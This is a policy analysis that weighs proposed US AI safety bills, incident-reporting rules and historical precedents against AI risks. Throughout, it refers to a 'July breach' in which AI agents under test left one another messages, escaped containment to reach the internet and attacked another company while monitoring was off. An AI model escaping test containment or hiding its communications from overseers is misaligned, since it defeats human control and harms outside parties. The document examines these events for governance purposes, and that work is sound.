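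Armed forces have the strongest reason to respond to a frightening capability by acquiring it. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, about 80,000 American personnel use the Maven targeting system, and adding language models to it made targeting five times faster. Ukraine's General Staff says robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent. A government that sees a rival's drones win easily will probably order better drones. One of lc's critics argued that the military use of nuclear power faced the strongest public pressure but largely escaped regulation. An AI disaster could similarly lead to strict rules for the public and few for military laboratories.

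The October response to Anthropic's visa incident already leans towards the military. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, will design the reporting process. Hoefer reports that the practices the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published the next day are voluntary. A defence official may get information that companies would not give to a civilian regulator, but if the reports stay secret, they cannot create public pressure for a law.

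### When crises have led to international agreements

Chernobyl is the best example of a disaster that produced international law quickly. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation two days later. By the end of September, countries had agreed on two conventions, one requiring early notification of nuclear accidents and the other providing for mutual assistance. They worked through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

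Efforts to protect the ozone layer also had an existing institution behind them. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. The United Nations had been organising talks before the discovery, and the American manufacturer DuPont could expect to profit from substitutes.

Other disasters led to much less. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, since the harm stayed inside one country. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but led at first to a non-binding action plan. Covid-19 harmed every country, but the World Health Organization's members needed more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in May 2025 without the United States and with no means of enforcing it.

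AI harm could easily cross borders, but no international body has comparable expertise and powers over AI. Governments also lack a shared rule for when to tell one another about an incident, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes one. The United States and China would also have to agree while each is trying to stay ahead of the other. If an AI disaster did bring them together, the easiest first step would be an agreement to notify each other of incidents, because neither country would have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

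## Would the reform address the real risks?

If Congress passes an AI safety law in the next year or two, it will probably start from the bills already before it, whether or not a disaster comes first. The bills are public, so people can already assess whether a rushed version would address the right dangers. China's ban on implanting edited embryos is a reason to do so early, because it addressed the practice that had made headlines but not weak hospital review.

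### Four risks, and a dispute over which comes first

"Real risks" here means four dangers. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with a model's help, above all through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control is unintended harm that nobody stops in time. Concentrated power is the danger that a few companies, or a government that controls them, gain an advantage that courts, voters and competitors can no longer check. Everyday harms are already common and include fake nudes, dangerous advice from chatbots and unfair automated decisions.

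The evidence is uneven across the risks. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models under stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The safeguards were a precaution and do not prove that anyone could have done it. The evidence on hacking is stronger. In early December 2026 the two companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade the standards. The evidence on loss of control consists of the July breach and the visa forms that an Anthropic model filed by mistake. Concentrated power has produced the fewest incidents, but that may only be because it would not take the form of an incident.

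People who study these dangers disagree about which is most serious. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is human extinction through loss of control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, which gives institutions time to adapt. They warn that strict controls designed for superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies. The July breach is some evidence against their view, because the models attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them. But the damage was small and ordinary security work contained it, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

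### What the four bills contain

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut a system down, cut off its users or suspend an account. It covers companies that offer outsiders AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from them. If the Department of Homeland Security decides that a "covered incident" has occurred, it could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the system. A company that disobeys could pay up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

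The FRONTIER Act relies on published plans and outside inspection. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the July version, which sorts developers into three tiers:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A company that also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year.
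- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also keep an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses, to judge whether the plan is good enough.

The Commerce Department could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's later revision keeps the outside inspectors but, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal safety standards.

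Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think its licence for releasing advanced models would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the four in their judgement. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor that states may exceed.

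| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool | Ability to shut systems down | Safety plans and outside inspection | Licence before release | Federal standards and testing |
| Who checks the models | No routine check | Licensed private bodies | Licensed private bodies | Government evaluators |
| When officials can step in | After an incident | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Before release | Before internal or external use |
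| Models used only inside a company | Doubtful | Covered | Licence applies to release | Covered |

### Testing the bills against the July breach

OpenAI's account of the breach points to three main causes: the test environment leaked, a warning in late May did not reach the managers who needed it, and the company was not using its monitoring software on those tests.

A power to shut systems down addresses none of these causes, and it helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but it did not know that they had attacked anyone until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

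The Kill Switch Act might not even have applied. The incidents it covers include a system hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, as testing in a controlled environment. One could argue that the agents left any controlled environment once they were running code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the models were undergoing structured testing, which the bill doesn't define. The exclusion is sensible because companies need to provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory without filing a report each time. But it fits badly in a bill that its sponsors justified by an escape from a test. A better exclusion would cover only what stays inside the test environment.

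The FRONTIER Act does better because the July text of the bill makes loss of control a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. A developer must report it within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has happened. Agents in training that left one another messages and reached the internet arguably met that description in late May. A report then would have reached the Commerce Department more than a month before the attack. The requirement would also have given the staff who noticed the problem a legal reason to take it to their managers.

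The July text does not define loss of control, so a company could decide that the messages were a software fault. The safety plan must cover theft of model weights, incident response and decisions about internal use, but it need not cover containment during tests, the gap Subramanyam wanted to close.

Requiring a licence before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage, so it would never have applied for a licence. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release on July 9, the day the attack began. The same problem applies to the December cryptography findings, which came from models the public cannot use.

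The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the real risks, because its tests apply before a company uses a model internally. But the July breach happened during a test of dangerous abilities, and the Act would require more tests of that kind. Government evaluators who ran hacking tests in a poorly contained environment could cause another breach. Rules on containment should therefore take effect no later than the rules on testing.

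The other problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it was signed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the president signed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

Liability could work sooner, because a company would have a reason to be careful as soon as a future claim looked likely. Under the SAFE AI Act's rule, Hugging Face could have sought its costs from OpenAI without proving that anyone had meant to attack it. The sum would have been small, but the prospect of a large one might have persuaded OpenAI to turn its monitoring on. The details matter, and the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls liability the hardest piece of OpenAI's own regulatory proposals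 to pin down, because OpenAI states it as a single principle. Liability also does little about the worst disasters, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

### The other risks

The bills are better suited to stopping misuse for hacking than for biological attacks. A company could cut off criminals who were using its model to attack banks, but shutting a model down achieves little once somebody has used its advice to make a pathogen. The Kill Switch Act counts unintended harm as an incident only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The FRONTIER Act would at least make large developers assess in advance whether a model could help with biological weapons. None of the bills would recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and a Chinese developer with no business in the United States could ignore them. A separate bill would require screening of DNA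 orders, which may do more against a biological attack than any of these four.

A well-funded company that sells nothing could escape much of the regulation. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong post on the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act, points out that revenue thresholds miss laboratories with large investments and no revenue. The July bill kept such thresholds. Such a laboratory would still have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety plan, an auditor or a verification body. The Kill Switch Act would not cover it unless the department changed the definitions. This is a serious gap because such a laboratory uses its AI only internally.

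The bills do little about concentrated power, and some provisions could add to it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include most military use. But the act would require the Commerce Secretary to justify an emergency order at a hearing, allow a court to review the order, and bar other federal officials from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act has weaker checks. It allows an appeal to a federal court and requires a report to Congress on each order, but it exempts the information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so the public would find it hard to tell a necessary shutdown from a political one.

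These bills mostly leave out everyday harms. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk but left alone state laws that protect children or govern how people use AI. That division makes sense, because laws such as the Take It Down Act already deal with particular harms. The danger is that legislators will trade one kind of protection for another, as the European Parliament did when it banned nudification tools and delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

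### The drafts that are waiting

What a reform targets will largely depend on which drafts already exist and whether somebody independent can find out what went wrong. People can settle both before a crisis.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and other bills have adopted it. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, as does a bill that Anthropic offered to lawmakers in October, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The July breach fell far short of either figure. If a larger breach led Congress to pass one of these drafts in a hurry, legislators would probably keep the threshold without asking whether it suited the event.

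Companies write drafts as well. Anthropic's proposal became public when Politico published it on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change it. In the week after a disaster, legislators might not wait four days for critics to respond to a draft.

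Stricter bills have already been drafted too. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy programme to test the most powerful models before sale. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the programme as mandatory for developers. A House bill of June 25, 2026 would have made developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Congress could therefore choose a stricter law, and the party in power will matter as much as the incident, as it did for gun laws after mass shootings.

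### Reporting incidents

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the July breach probably did not qualify on that ground. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the state laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, while the federal draft would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. The state fines would be negligible for a company that spends billions on computing.

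The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice sets deadlines according to the harm. Developers have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm to people, property or the environment, with shorter deadlines for disrupted infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches. They must also explain the root cause as far as they know it, which the American laws do not clearly require. But the AI Act's duties generally apply to models on the European market, so it is unclear whether they cover a research model that never goes on sale.

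Under all these rules, a company gives officials its own account of events, mostly in confidence. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the July text, the public would see only anonymised totals, once a year from 2028. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it would have kept the public from learning of the breach if Hugging Face and OpenAI had said nothing.

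Employees are the other source of information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. An engineer could use the confidential channel that the bill opens to the public, but that channel is meant for incidents, not for reporting that an employer has ignored its own safety plan.

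### An independent investigator

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board's only job is to find the causes of accidents. It publishes its findings but cannot write rules or impose fines. Nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold facts. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise regulators as well as the industries they oversee.

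The board has already shown how this could work for AI. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, much of the attention went to the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. The board agreed that she was at fault, but it also found that the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its software was driving, and it supervised its drivers poorly. A rule against phones in test cars would not have fixed most of these problems.

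Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. It would need a legal right of access to a company's logs, staff and models, and enough experts to understand them. METR and Redwood Research did some of this work after the July breach, but only because OpenAI gave them access. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the July FRONTIER Act creates such a body. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would know the companies well but would be poorly placed to investigate a failure they had missed.

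An investigator also needs a rule for choosing which incidents to investigate. If it waits for 50 casualties, it will miss the chance to learn from less harmful incidents. The World Health Organization uses a more flexible test for outbreaks. A government must notify the organisation within 24 hours if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A similar test for AI would probably have caught the July breach, which was highly unusual and could easily have reached companies in other countries. It would have excluded an ordinary chatbot error.

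### Acting before a disaster

After vetoing an AI safety bill, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They argued that governments need not wait for a harm to happen if there is good evidence that it could. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. They recommended transparency, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting adverse events like the one for medicines. About three months later California passed SB 53, a mild law, without a disaster to prompt it. In Washington, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was also a warning without victims, and Bullock saw its effect most clearly in what Trump administration officials said and did.

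The main objection is that rules for harms nobody has seen may fit badly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says lawmakers then "scrambled" to adapt it to generative models. In 2026 they postponed a large part of it. But they could add the nudification ban in seven months only because the Act already existed. Correcting an early law that has a working agency behind it is much easier than writing a new one.

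A more specific objection is that the FDA is a poor model for regulating AI in several ways. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell, examines these problems. Customers can adapt an AI model or connect it to new tools after approval, whereas a drug is a fixed product. Drug trials measure known kinds of harm, but nobody can list the harms of a new AI model with much confidence. An AI system can also hurt people who never used it, while a bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it. And because many firms may build, adapt and run one system, it is unclear which of them should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval outright, but they expect that regulators would have to learn from lighter rules and better tests before they could use it well.

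The July breach suggests a different lesson from drug law, which is to review experiments before they begin. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, but it also sees the plan before anyone tests the drug on people, a power that the 1962 amendments strengthened. No equivalent rule requires an AI developer to show anyone how it will contain thousands of hacking agents before running them with their safeguards off. An official with 30 days to object to such a plan might have asked why the monitoring software was off. But requiring permission for an experiment does little good if the researchers withhold warnings, as the deaths of Jesse Gelsinger and Mei showed.

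Whatever form regulation takes, the agency needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposed gate for new models would be only as strong as CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. It also thinks that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The July bill dropped both and gave the work to a new under secretary with almost no provision for staff. An understaffed licensing office would have to either delay every model or approve them all without proper review.

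### Expiry dates and reviews

Congress may pass a bad law in a panic, and sunset clauses, which make a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it, have a mixed record as a remedy. Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005 and then made most of them permanent. An expiry date can also endanger a useful law. A 2015 Act that lets companies share information about cyberattacks needs renewal, but a long-term extension has stalled, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

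Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, under a law that Congress must renew every five years. Each renewal makes legislators examine how the agency is performing. It also gives the companies a regular chance to bargain, since the agency would lose many of its reviewers if the law lapsed. An AI agency that depended on such renewals would have to bargain with some of the richest companies in the world each time.

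The time limits in the drafts are a better idea. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and officials could renew an order only by making a fresh finding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft limited its override of state rules about AI development to three years, so that states would get their powers back if the federal system disappointed them. Expiry dates suit powers like these, which restrict somebody and are open to abuse, but they suit the duty to report incidents much less, because reporting becomes more valuable as the records build up.

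Definitions need regular review. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to reconsider its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending every two years, but only allows them to raise the thresholds. This is a flaw because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model today could miss some in a few years. Officials would then have to go back to Congress to get it lowered. The Kill Switch Act lets the department revise its definitions every year in either direction.

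### When the first case is too large

Drug regulators could learn from disasters because each was small enough for society to survive. An engineered pandemic, or a powerful AI system that people could not shut down, might leave no chance to write a better law. There are only partial solutions to this problem.

One approach is to learn from small failures of the same kind. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they corrected the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same error at full power could be disastrous. No one had a duty to pass the warning on, and it never reached operators at other plants. Eighteen months later almost the same sequence of events melted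 part of the reactor at Three Mile Island, which the same company had designed. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in late May. Such cases are the best argument for reporting rules that cover near misses.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that only weak systems fail in small ways, a long record of minor escapes could teach regulators how to catch only systems that are easy to catch. That objection is strongest for the most extreme risk and much weaker for hacking and misuse by people, where the next attack will probably resemble the last one on a larger scale.

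Regulators could also limit how fast the danger grows before anyone knows exactly what form it will take. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Such limits do not depend on a previous disaster, and they would allow more time for testing and inspection. They would also delay useful products, and they would bind American companies but not Chinese ones unless Beijing agreed to similar limits. Officials would have to choose a measure of capability that companies could not easily game, and write it into rules before seeing the failure those rules were meant to prevent.
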